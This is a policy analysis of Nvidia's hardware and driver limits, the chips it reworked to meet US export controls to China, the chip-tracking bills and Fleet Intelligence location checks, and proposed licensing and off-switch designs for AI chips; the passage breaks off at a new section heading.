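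The limiter looks better when judged against Nvidia's original announcement, which promised only to make GeForce cards less attractive to miners. For almost a year, including much of the shortage, a limited card mined at 50 to 70 percent of its full speed, and buyers paid noticeably less for it than for an unrestricted one. The full unlock came after the boom had passed. A company trying to separate miners from gamers could reasonably be satisfied with that, although there is no good evidence that the limiter helped many more gamers get cards.

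The second reading is fairer for a commercial limit, but it depends heavily on when Ethereum mining ended. Ethereum's developers, not Nvidia, chose that date, and they had already postponed it. If mining had stayed profitable for two more years, the miner who bought a limited card in May 2021 would have lost only about 10 percent of the card's total output instead of 26 percent, and every gamer with a limited card could have sold it to a miner as a nearly unrestricted mining card.

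## Limits built into the hardware

Nvidia builds some limits into its chips at the factory, by leaving out a circuit or permanently disabling it. New drivers and other software can't remove these limits, and they have lasted much longer than limits in drivers. Miners defeated the mining limiter with new software before Nvidia turned it off with a new driver. Some hardware limits keep gaming cards out of professional work. Others made chips legal to sell in China, where some buyers had the motive and the skill to remove the limits.

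### Missing circuits, burned fuses and hidden functions

When a card can't do something, its owner usually can't tell how Nvidia imposed that limit. The chip may lack a circuit for the job, although software can sometimes produce the same result more slowly with other circuits.

In other cases the circuit is present but permanently disabled. Large chips often come out of the factory with faults, so Nvidia designs them with spare processor blocks, tests each chip, and burns fuses that set which blocks stay off. The AD102 chip in the RTX 4090 has 144 blocks, according to TechPowerUp, and the card uses 128 of them. Nvidia can therefore sell chips with several faulty blocks, and it can also turn off working blocks to make a slower product. An owner can't restore a burned fuse, though a mistake in how the chip reads its fuses might let someone get around them.

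The weakest type of limit leaves the circuit working, but the driver is programmed not to use it on cheaper models, which it identifies by the card's identity number. Anyone who changes the number or the driver can remove this limit, although it can look like a hardware limit.

### What gaming cards lack

Double-precision arithmetic is the oldest of these dividing lines. The table compares its speed with that of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip.

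| Generation | GeForce cards | Data-center chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal (2016) | 1/32 | 1/2 (P100) |
| Ampere (2020) | 1/64 | 1/2 (A100) |
| Blackwell (2024–2025) | 1/64 | 1/2 (B200), about 1/64 (B300) |

Nvidia used to limit double-precision (64-bit) performance in some gaming products by slowing down circuits already on the chip. The GeForce GTX 780 of 2013 had the same chip design as the first Titan, which could run double precision at a third of its 32-bit speed, but Nvidia held the GTX 780 to 1/24. In later gaming chips, Nvidia left out most of the double-precision circuits. Each block of an Ampere gaming chip has 128 units for 32-bit work and only two for double precision, which are included so that programs that need them can run.

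No hack can add the missing units, so no one has bypassed this limit. By 2017, however, it no longer kept AI developers from using gaming cards.

The missing units are doubtful evidence that Nvidia wanted to restrict anyone. Nvidia has since cut double precision on a data-center chip too. HSSL's *NVIDIA Reaffirms Commitment to FP64 as Future GPUs Target Stronger HPC Performance* gives about 1.2 trillion double-precision operations a second for the B300, against 34 trillion for the older H200. On this measure, one of Nvidia's most expensive chips is roughly level with an RTX 4090. Nvidia presumably used the space for AI arithmetic instead, and a similar trade-off may explain much of the cut on gaming chips.

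Most GeForce cards also lack error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair values when a fault flips a bit. A laboratory running a simulation for weeks may need this, while someone training a neural network can often tolerate an occasional wrong bit. The chip itself isn't always the reason a card lacks error correction. The professional RTX A6000 has it and the RTX 3090 does not, although both use the GA102 chip.

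The most recent loss was NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Two RTX 3090s could exchange about 112 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over it, counting both directions, but the RTX 4090 of 2022 has no NVLink connector. According to TechPowerUp, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the company needed the connections for "something else" and wanted to fit in as much AI processing as it could. Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090* reports that he also said PCIe Gen 5, the newest version of the ordinary slot for graphics cards, would be fast enough to replace NVLink.

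The second explanation was wrong. TweakTown's *NVIDIA kills NVLink support for Ada Lovelace, a silent death for SLI* pointed out that the new cards do not support PCIe 5.0. They use PCIe 4.0, which carries about 64 GB/s, a little over half of what NVLink did. The explanation about space is more believable, because Nvidia's professional cards with the same chip have no NVLink either. But removing NVLink also suited Nvidia's pricing, since customers who wanted the fast connection on a current chip now had to buy a far more expensive data-center product.

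### Hidden functions that owners got back

In 2013 a hobbyist called Gnif wanted to run three monitors from a GeForce GTX 690 under Linux. The card could do this under Windows, according to Hackaday (2013), but Nvidia's Linux driver allowed it only on the Quadro K5000, the professional counterpart, which cost about twice as much. Gnif found that parts on the circuit board set the card's identity number, and altered them so that the driver recognized one of the card's two GPUs as a K5000. Tom's Hardware's *Tweaker Turns GeForce GTX 690 Into a Quadro K5000* explains that this confirmed Gnif's suspicion that the driver had been the only obstacle.

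Gnif had to change the hardware, but the limit was in the driver's list of approved models. Changing the card's identity could not add missing circuits or enable disabled ones. D3ad0ne (2013) likewise noted in *Convert your GTX 690 into a Quadro K5000* that the change enabled some Quadro features but might not unlock cores.

The RTX 4090 allows a closer comparison, because Nvidia limited the connection between cards in two ways. It removed NVLink, and it used the driver to stop one card from reading another's memory directly through the PCIe slots. Data has to go through the computer's processor and main memory instead, which causes delays when several cards share an AI model. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs*, a developer's account from February 2026, found that the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 could all make direct transfers. It calls the block purely a way to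 push people toward professional cards, where Nvidia allows the transfers.

Owners of the RTX 4090 at first had trouble finding out that the block existed. Users in *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, described failed tests of direct transfers. Later drivers correctly reported the function as disabled. By then, one of the users had switched to a modified driver from tinygrad, an open-source machine-learning project. morgangiraud (2024) published notes on using that driver in May 2024, about a year and a half after the card went on sale. Tinygrad could build on the kernel modules whose source code Nvidia had released in 2022.

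Direct transfers therefore returned to the RTX 4090, but nobody can restore NVLink. In *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a user who restored direct transfers between two RTX 5090s measured a gain of only about 2.7 percent, from a single run. Systems with more cards might benefit more, but a buyer who needs very fast connections still has to pay for them.

### The A800 and H800

In late August 2022 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-center chips to China. Nvidia warned that this put $400 million in quarterly sales at risk, according to Fortune (2023). Rules issued in October applied to chips that both passed a threshold for computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Developers train large models on many chips at once, and slow connections make the chips lose time waiting for one another.

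In response to the US export ban, Nvidia offered China the A800, which AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* describes as essentially the A100 with slower connections. The A100's links ran at 600 GB/s, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* gives 400 GB/s for the A800's. Nvidia later made the H800 the same way, by cutting the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s.

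A government had now set the limit, and Nvidia could sell the chip only if the limit held. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test, according to Euronews (2022). It told AI Business that the hardware itself ensured this, but did not explain how. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that Nvidia had used a lock like the one on mining cards. Permanently disabling four of the A100's 12 NVLink connections, which carry 50 GB/s each, would be simpler and would also leave the A800's 400 GB/s.

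No one seems to have publicly reported restoring the A800's full link speed. This is better evidence than the survival of most of Nvidia's commercial limits, because Chinese AI companies had a strong reason to try. It isn't conclusive, since a company that succeeded would have kept quiet about it.

The limit also failed because the chips, even with slower links, were still very good for training AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October rule in which the Commerce Department revised its limits, had already said that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

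The Bureau stopped using link speed as a threshold and relied on a score for computing power called total processing performance. The score is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under the strictest controls. The A100 can do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The table gives figures for the versions that Nvidia makes for large servers.

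| Chip | Link speed | Processing score |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,992 |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 4,992 |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | About 15,800 |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | About 15,800 |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 2,368 |

Slower links did not affect the score, so the A800 and H800 now needed licenses, as did the RTX 4090 and several other products that Nvidia (2023) listed for its investors. The government had planned to give companies 30 days before the curbs took effect, but it applied them to several of these products the following Monday, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

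### Designing to the new threshold

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reversed the compromise, with full-speed links and much less computing power. The new rule also set thresholds for performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so that buyers could not get around it with a larger number of small chips. A data-center chip needed a license, or at least advance notice to the government, if it scored 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scored 2,368 and had an area of about 814 square millimeters, for a density of 2.9, so it fell just under the score threshold in the first test and the density threshold in the second.

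Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Generating text with a trained model depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its processing score. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20 as well.

At the end of 2023, about ten weeks after the government announced the rule, Nvidia began selling gamers in China the RTX 4090 D in place of the RTX 4090. Nvidia left 114 processor blocks active instead of 128, which reduced the score from about 5,285 to 4,707. TechPowerUp reported that the first review found the card 5 to 6 percent slower in games and slower at generating images with AI.

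A data-center chip with the RTX 4090 D's performance density, about 7.7, would have fallen under the strictest controls. But the rule exempts chips that have a total processing performance below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia's license prohibits using GeForce cards in data centers, which presumably helps the company show that the RTX 4090 D qualifies.

Disabling blocks only partly limits a chip's speed, which also depends on how fast the remaining blocks run. An owner who raised the RTX 4090 D's clock speed by 2 percent would push its real performance past 4,800, and a 12 percent increase would match the RTX 4090's rated score. TechPowerUp had heard before the launch that Nvidia would restrict such changes. But according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*, Nvidia left the power limit adjustable, and owners could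 recover the lost performance.

### The RTX 5090 D

In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090 D, which had as many active blocks as the ordinary RTX 5090 but an advertised AI speed 29 percent lower, at 2,375 trillion operations a second instead of 3,352. These figures are for 4-bit numbers and include a shortcut that doubles the speed by skipping zeros. Without the shortcut, the RTX 5090 D does about 1,188 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that by four bits gives a score of 4,750, which is 50 points below the threshold. Nasir's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reported the same score.

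How Nvidia slowed the AI circuits is not publicly known. Before the launch, several sites reported that the card would lock itself after three seconds if it detected certain AI work or cryptocurrency mining, and that it would not work alongside another GPU. If true, this would be a second case of Nvidia limiting a particular kind of calculation. But Tom's Hardware and HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* both relied on one user of the Chinese forum Chiphell. Without an independent test or confirmation from Nvidia, the claim is too poorly supported to use as a precedent.

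HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction*, another article from before the launch, predicted that the limit would be in software and would probably fail. It noted that the mining limiter had to withstand miners, while a limit for China might have to withstand a state that could use spies to obtain an unrestricted driver. A limit built into fixed circuits would remove that risk, because there would be no unrestricted driver to steal.

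Retailers in China reportedly stopped selling the RTX 5090 D within months. The reason was unclear, but TrendForce relayed a suggestion that the card's computing power or memory speed was still too high for American export controls. Nvidia then introduced a second version with 25 percent less memory and memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*.

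### What a permanent limit gives up

The revised RTX 5090 D shows how crude a fixed limit can be. In tests by Expreview, reported in Wccftech's *China Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Performance*, the card was about 2 percent slower than the first version in games, 10 percent slower in AI work, and up to 25 percent slower in some productivity programs. The export controls were aimed at AI, but people using the card for other professional work could lose more performance than AI developers.

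The mining limiter could slow mining without slowing other programs. Reducing a card's memory or number of processor blocks slows every task that needs them, whether the owner is training a weapons model or editing a film. Designers can limit a part that matters more for one use than another, as Nvidia did with double precision, but that part may not remain the right one to limit. The American government restricted chips by link speed, then decided about a year later that this was the wrong thing to measure.

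By then Nvidia had sold A800s and H800s in China. The government could stop further sales, but neither it nor Nvidia could tighten the limit on chips customers already owned. A license server might have made that possible.

### How quickly Nvidia redesigned its products

Nvidia had the A800 in production by the end of October 2022, about two months after the first restrictions. The RTX 4090 D took about ten weeks. Both were changes to existing designs, which partly explains the speed, but Nvidia still had to prepare new models, price them and persuade customers to accept reduced performance. It did so even when demand exceeded its supply of chips. In October 2023 it told investors that demand elsewhere was strong enough that the new restrictions would not meaningfully affect its near-term results.

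Nvidia was thus willing to build a government's limit into its products when the alternative was losing a market. It also gave up as little performance as it could. The H20, RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D all scored within 2 percent of the applicable threshold. Companies ordinarily comply with numerical rules this way, so if a limit doesn't fully capture the government's concern, a company is likely to sell a chip that meets the limit but still raises the concern.

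A chip can also lose its market for reasons unrelated to how well the limit works. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough, says China*, the Hong Kong site HKEPC reported that China had blocked imports of the revised RTX 5090 D. If the report is right, Nvidia lost Chinese sales of a card it had redesigned to satisfy the US government.

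## What Nvidia says and does when governments ask for controls

When the US government limited the performance of chips that could be sold to China, Nvidia had a compliant product ready in about two months. It was much less willing to accept controls that would keep working after a sale. In August 2025 it said that its GPUs had no remote shut-off and never should. But by the end of November 2026 it was telling cloud companies outside the United States that they would have to run software to check where their GPUs are.

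### The case against kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, responds to proposals for hardware "kill switches". These built-in controls could disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia wrote that its GPUs did not have kill switches and should not.

Nvidia's main argument is that a remote shut-off would be a security risk. Its GPUs are used in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centers. If they all had the same shut-off, anyone who stole the credentials for it or found a flaw in it could also turn them off. That would make it a single point of failure, whereas good security practice is to layer several safeguards so that one flaw can't bring down the whole system.

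Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted users' communications, but the government kept copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the government's access undermined users' confidence. But the best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze described in 1994, let users keep the strong encryption while blocking the government's access. This is better evidence that users can defeat a built-in control than that hackers will take it over.

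Nvidia made one exception, for software that customers consent to. Some people had suggested phone features such as remote wipe as a model for GPUs. Nvidia replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user" are not hardware backdoors, and that it had always supported monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to.

The post was partly for readers in China. That summer, Chinese authorities had questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that a tracking bill in Congress had added to their concerns. It argues that backdoors and tracking were the same problem for Nvidia, because suspicion of either could drive away foreign customers.

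### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced that bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. Members of both parties, including Foster, sponsored a version in the House. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to check whether anyone had diverted them to a forbidden destination.

The method its supporters discuss most works by timing a signal. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explained it to Transformer. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which sends back a reply that proves its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

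Signals in optical fiber travel roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server there within 10 milliseconds. The signal had time to travel only about 1,000 kilometers each way, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. To fake a nearby location, someone would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a different machine.

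*The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the location estimate is precise to about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in.

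The bill does not require a kill switch. The Action Fund quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring "any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. As quoted, the clause would still let a chipmaker choose to build a kill switch, although the group says the bill forbids them. Even so, Nvidia argued in its post against a much stronger control than the one before Congress.

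The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill in March 2026, and Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would choose among several mechanisms, including location checks by signal and "periodic" inspections of the sites where the chips are supposed to be. It would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, or an operator can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

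The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, congressional leaders were still expected to release the text, so the final wording on deadlines and kill switches could differ from these earlier versions.

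### Nvidia's own limits

For years, Nvidia has restricted what people do with its chips, so critics could accuse it of objecting to such controls only when a government wants them. Whether that accusation is fair depends on how closely Nvidia's own limits resemble the controls it condemned.

| Limit | Did Nvidia disclose it? | Could the owner refuse it? | Could Nvidia trigger it remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
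| Data-center clause | Yes, in the driver license | Only by keeping an old driver or using someone else's | No |
| vGPU licensing | Yes | Yes, by using the GPU without vGPU | In effect, by not renewing licenses |
| Block on GeForce cards in virtual machines | No, users saw only a general error | Only by keeping an old driver or disguising the virtual machine | No |
| Mining limiter (LHR) | Yes, but not how it worked | No, except by bypassing it | No, it responded to mining |
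| Slower links on the A800 and H800 | Yes | No | No, the limit was permanent |

Only vGPU licensing has a remote element, and Nvidia can reasonably reply that a disclosed license check on optional software is not a hidden remote shut-off. The customer knows about the check before buying and can use the same GPU at full speed without the software. The kind of kill switch Nvidia condemned would affect the whole chip, and its owner might not know it was there.

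This reply answers the charge of hypocrisy about kill switches, but Nvidia objected to more than kill switches. In a heading in the post, it wrote that "Hard-Coded, Single-Point Controls Are Always a Bad Idea", and it also objected to putting flaws in chips "beyond user control". The mining limiter was meant to be beyond the user's control, and the slower links on the A800 were presumably hard-coded. Nvidia could correctly answer that neither gave an outsider a way to attack the chip, but this suggests that the danger lies in remote access rather than hard-coding.

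Firmware signing is harder to reconcile with the word "always". Someone who stole Nvidia's signing keys might be able to write firmware that disabled its GPUs, so the keys are already a single point of failure. Nvidia has evidently decided that this central control is worth having if it guards the keys well enough. The 2022 theft of its Windows code-signing certificates shows that it can't always do so. That supports Nvidia's warning about kill switches, but it also makes the company's own firmware signing look less safe.

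### From "potentially infeasible" to a requirement

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argued against the bill on more practical grounds. In July 2025, it and other groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, it called the proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In the version of the bill that Rehman quotes, the tracking requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and relies on techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. If companies convinced the Commerce Department that no tracking method was ready by then, they might face a much weaker rule.

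Foster disputes that the companies were in any doubt. He told MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He said they put nothing in writing, but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

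Foster cosponsored the bill and has an interest in making it look practical, so his account needs some support from other sources, and it has a fair amount. According to the Action Fund, Nvidia had already said that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop". If so, its private assurance was less new than it seemed. Researchers had also demonstrated the method on H100 chips. IAPS estimated that a firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. It also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 timing servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

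The trade association may have been honest. It speaks for many companies, and a system that Nvidia could build fairly easily might be difficult for a firm whose chips cannot prove their identity. Industry groups also wanted proof that tracking worked at a global scale. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22 because nobody can prove this without first deploying the system.

Meanwhile, Nvidia was deploying a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it had announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their GPUs across different data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia was promoting the tool in May 2026 as a way to see a company's GPUs worldwide, monitor their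 health and check their integrity. The tool was free, open source and largely optional.

That changed in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on November 6 that computing providers in the region had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs to AI developers) outside the United States. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

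Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The industry would now find it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least for Nvidia's newer chips.

### Why Nvidia's incentives changed

Catching smugglers does not protect Nvidia's sales as its earlier limits did, because someone has already paid full price for the smuggled chips. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. It also quotes David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. His accusation does not prove what Nvidia knew, but the company had no commercial reason to look hard for smuggling.

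By late 2026 Nvidia was finding it harder to ignore smuggling. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That claim was hard to defend even then, because the Financial Times had traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months, and Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly connected to smuggling. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

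Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that Nvidia stopped selling to in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. Huang told the senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes, but that he had not believed it was diverting chips. The hearing followed a controversy over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers and advocates thought the affair made new chip laws more likely.

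New export rules gave Nvidia a more direct commercial reason to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued them in November to stop Chinese companies from renting, in third countries, the chips they are not allowed to buy. Martin writes that the rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. But according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, the rules date from November 19 and require a license for shipments to any data center, in any country, that supplies a large amount of computing to companies in restricted countries. Either way, Nvidia could lose sales to legitimate customers if the government did not trust them.

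International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company, sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the company, told Martin that it would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so would help get its customers approved. He also worried that the rules were "vilifying an entire region", because customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. O'Gara and colleagues predicted something close to his reaction, that firms would accept monitoring in return for market access, and the tool has become a way for Nvidia to keep selling in Southeast Asia.

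The bills in Congress added to the pressure. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Nvidia may have hoped that a voluntary program would persuade lawmakers to write milder rules, or to accept Fleet Intelligence as the mechanism the Chip Security Act would require. Nvidia has not said so, and because several pressures arrived in the same month, nobody outside the company can tell which mattered most.

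### What happens to a customer who refuses

Fleet Intelligence reports on GPUs but does not limit their use. It estimates a GPU's location from data about the server and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nothing in Nvidia's announcement suggests that a GPU would slow down or stop if it were in the wrong country or if its owner removed the software.

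In its 2025 post, Nvidia defended software that was optional and under the user's control. Under the requirement, this software is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds, but the customer still knows about it and it still can't shut anything down.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the requirement covers or what it will do to a company that declines. The rule for Southeast Asia suggests such a company would lose its official partner status, and Megaspeed's case suggests Nvidia might also stop selling to it. Those penalties would be serious for a business that needs the next generation of chips every year or two, but they wouldn't affect the GPUs it already has. A customer whose vGPU licenses lapse can lose most of its computing speed within about a week, so Nvidia enforces payment for its software more strictly than it apparently plans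 to enforce this rule against smuggling.

Smugglers have the least to lose by refusing. Grunewald told Transformer that they usually buy through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which relabels the chips, ships them to China and disappears. Such a company doesn't need Nvidia's goodwill, and if it isn't a neocloud, the requirement may not apply to it. Smugglers are also thought to have taken more GPUs to China in 2024 alone than the 100,000 now covered.

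The tool should still make some kinds of diversion harder to hide. Megaspeed could apparently keep inspectors away from certain boxes, but an operator that had to produce a signed reply from every GPU would need to explain any missing replies. However, according to Voltgrid News, the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on work only with Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the H100, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a chip's location.

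A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, a location check will correctly show that the GPUs are in Malaysia. Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rules worldwide, but it has to rely on cloud companies to check their own customers.

In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had come to recognize that no company could stop smuggling alone. Foster's planned bill on operating licenses would go further than reporting. Enforcing it on chips that customers already have might require Nvidia to build something much closer to the control it rejected in 2025.

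## How far these precedents carry over to governing AI chips

Foster could build on existing work on operating licenses. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had already designed firmware for offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a signed permit from a regulator and needs no constant network connection. Nvidia's vGPU licensing works similarly, and Nvidia has also imposed limits that roughly resemble the other main proposals for governing AI chips.

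| Governance proposal | Closest Nvidia case | What the proposal needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | vGPU licensing | A check inside the chip that covers every use of it |
| Limits on particular workloads | Lite Hash Rate (LHR) | A way to recognize work that developers can vary and disguise |
| Attestation for a regulator | Signed firmware and the H100's attestation | Protection against an owner who opens the chip |
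| Conditions on a sale | Data-center clause | Penalties that matter to buyers who don't need Nvidia's goodwill |

Conditions on a sale carry over most directly. The data-center clause worked on Sakura Internet, and the Fleet Intelligence requirement should work on similar businesses that depend on Nvidia. A government can also send inspectors and prosecute, whereas Nvidia's license gives it little power beyond asking questions. Neither approach does much to stop a shell company that buys chips once and disappears, which is one reason to want a limit inside the chip.

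### A permit that the chip checks

In Petrie's design, a permit is a small file that specifies one chip, a serial number and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) that the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. After a secure startup, the process runs as follows:

1. The chip looks in its permanent memory for a permit.
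2. It checks that the permit is for this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no permit passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does no computing.
4. If one passes, the chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the permit twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another permit.

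Petrie's example permit allows a million billion cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under seven days. An isolated site could request new permits by email. If the regulator stopped issuing them, the site's chips would stop within about a week, unless the owner had stockpiled permits. Petrie suggests that regulators guard against this by requiring attestation that a chip has used its old permits before they issue more.

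The chip has to record which permits it has used, in memory that its owner can't alter. Petrie suggests spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If it had 100 and burned one for each permit, a permit would have to last 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Restarts make this worse, because the chip loses whatever time is left on its current permit when it powers off. As a fallback, the chip could generate a request containing random data each time it starts, for the regulator to sign and return. The chip would reject old replies, but an isolated site would have to contact the regulator after every power cut.

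Unlike vGPU licensing, this design covers the whole GPU, even if it runs no virtual machines. Its check runs in signed firmware, whereas Nvidia's runs in a driver on the customer's computer. People have imitated Nvidia's license server, but a server imitating the regulator's could not sign permits without the regulator's private key.

Petrie thinks the firmware would probably be simpler than the 2021 mining limiter because the firmware wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Petrie estimates three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and as little as a year to deployment, including on chips already sold. These estimates depend on the chips having signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old versions, and secure permanent memory. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, but it doesn't show how much of the memory is free.

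The mining limiter is still a useful warning because it first failed when Nvidia released a driver by mistake, not because mining was hard to recognize. Petrie describes a similar danger for offline licensing if the manufacturer ever signs a flawed firmware version.

### Thousands of checks on one chip

An attacker with the chip in a laboratory might also defeat firmware licensing by attacking one of its few points of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data, and disables it unless the block has recently received permission.

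A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the owner passes to the authorizer. The authorizer returns a license that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the license's signature against a public key hardwired into its circuits and adds to its allowance, which then falls with each operation. Since the chip stops unless it keeps receiving new licenses, nobody has to send an "off" signal to a hidden chip.

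Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. To use a locked chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. For the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3, that would mean more than ten million separate alterations. Nvidia's commercial limits had no comparable protection, and a miner had to defeat the limiter only once, in software.

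Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add defenses against glitches (brief electrical disturbances that make a circuit skip a check) and against attackers who infer a circuit's secrets from its power use. Power measurements are less of a threat to Petrie's main design, whose blocks store no secret key. Glitches remain a problem, although Petrie argues that an attacker would need thousands of successful glitches on the same chip.

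The design also has drawbacks for honest owners. A flaw in the security blocks could stop legitimate work, and every renewal would send about 10 kilobytes out of the data center, which a company guarding its models might not like. Nobody has yet manufactured such a chip, and even after someone does, older chips without the blocks will take years to go out of use.

### What the main studies say about readiness

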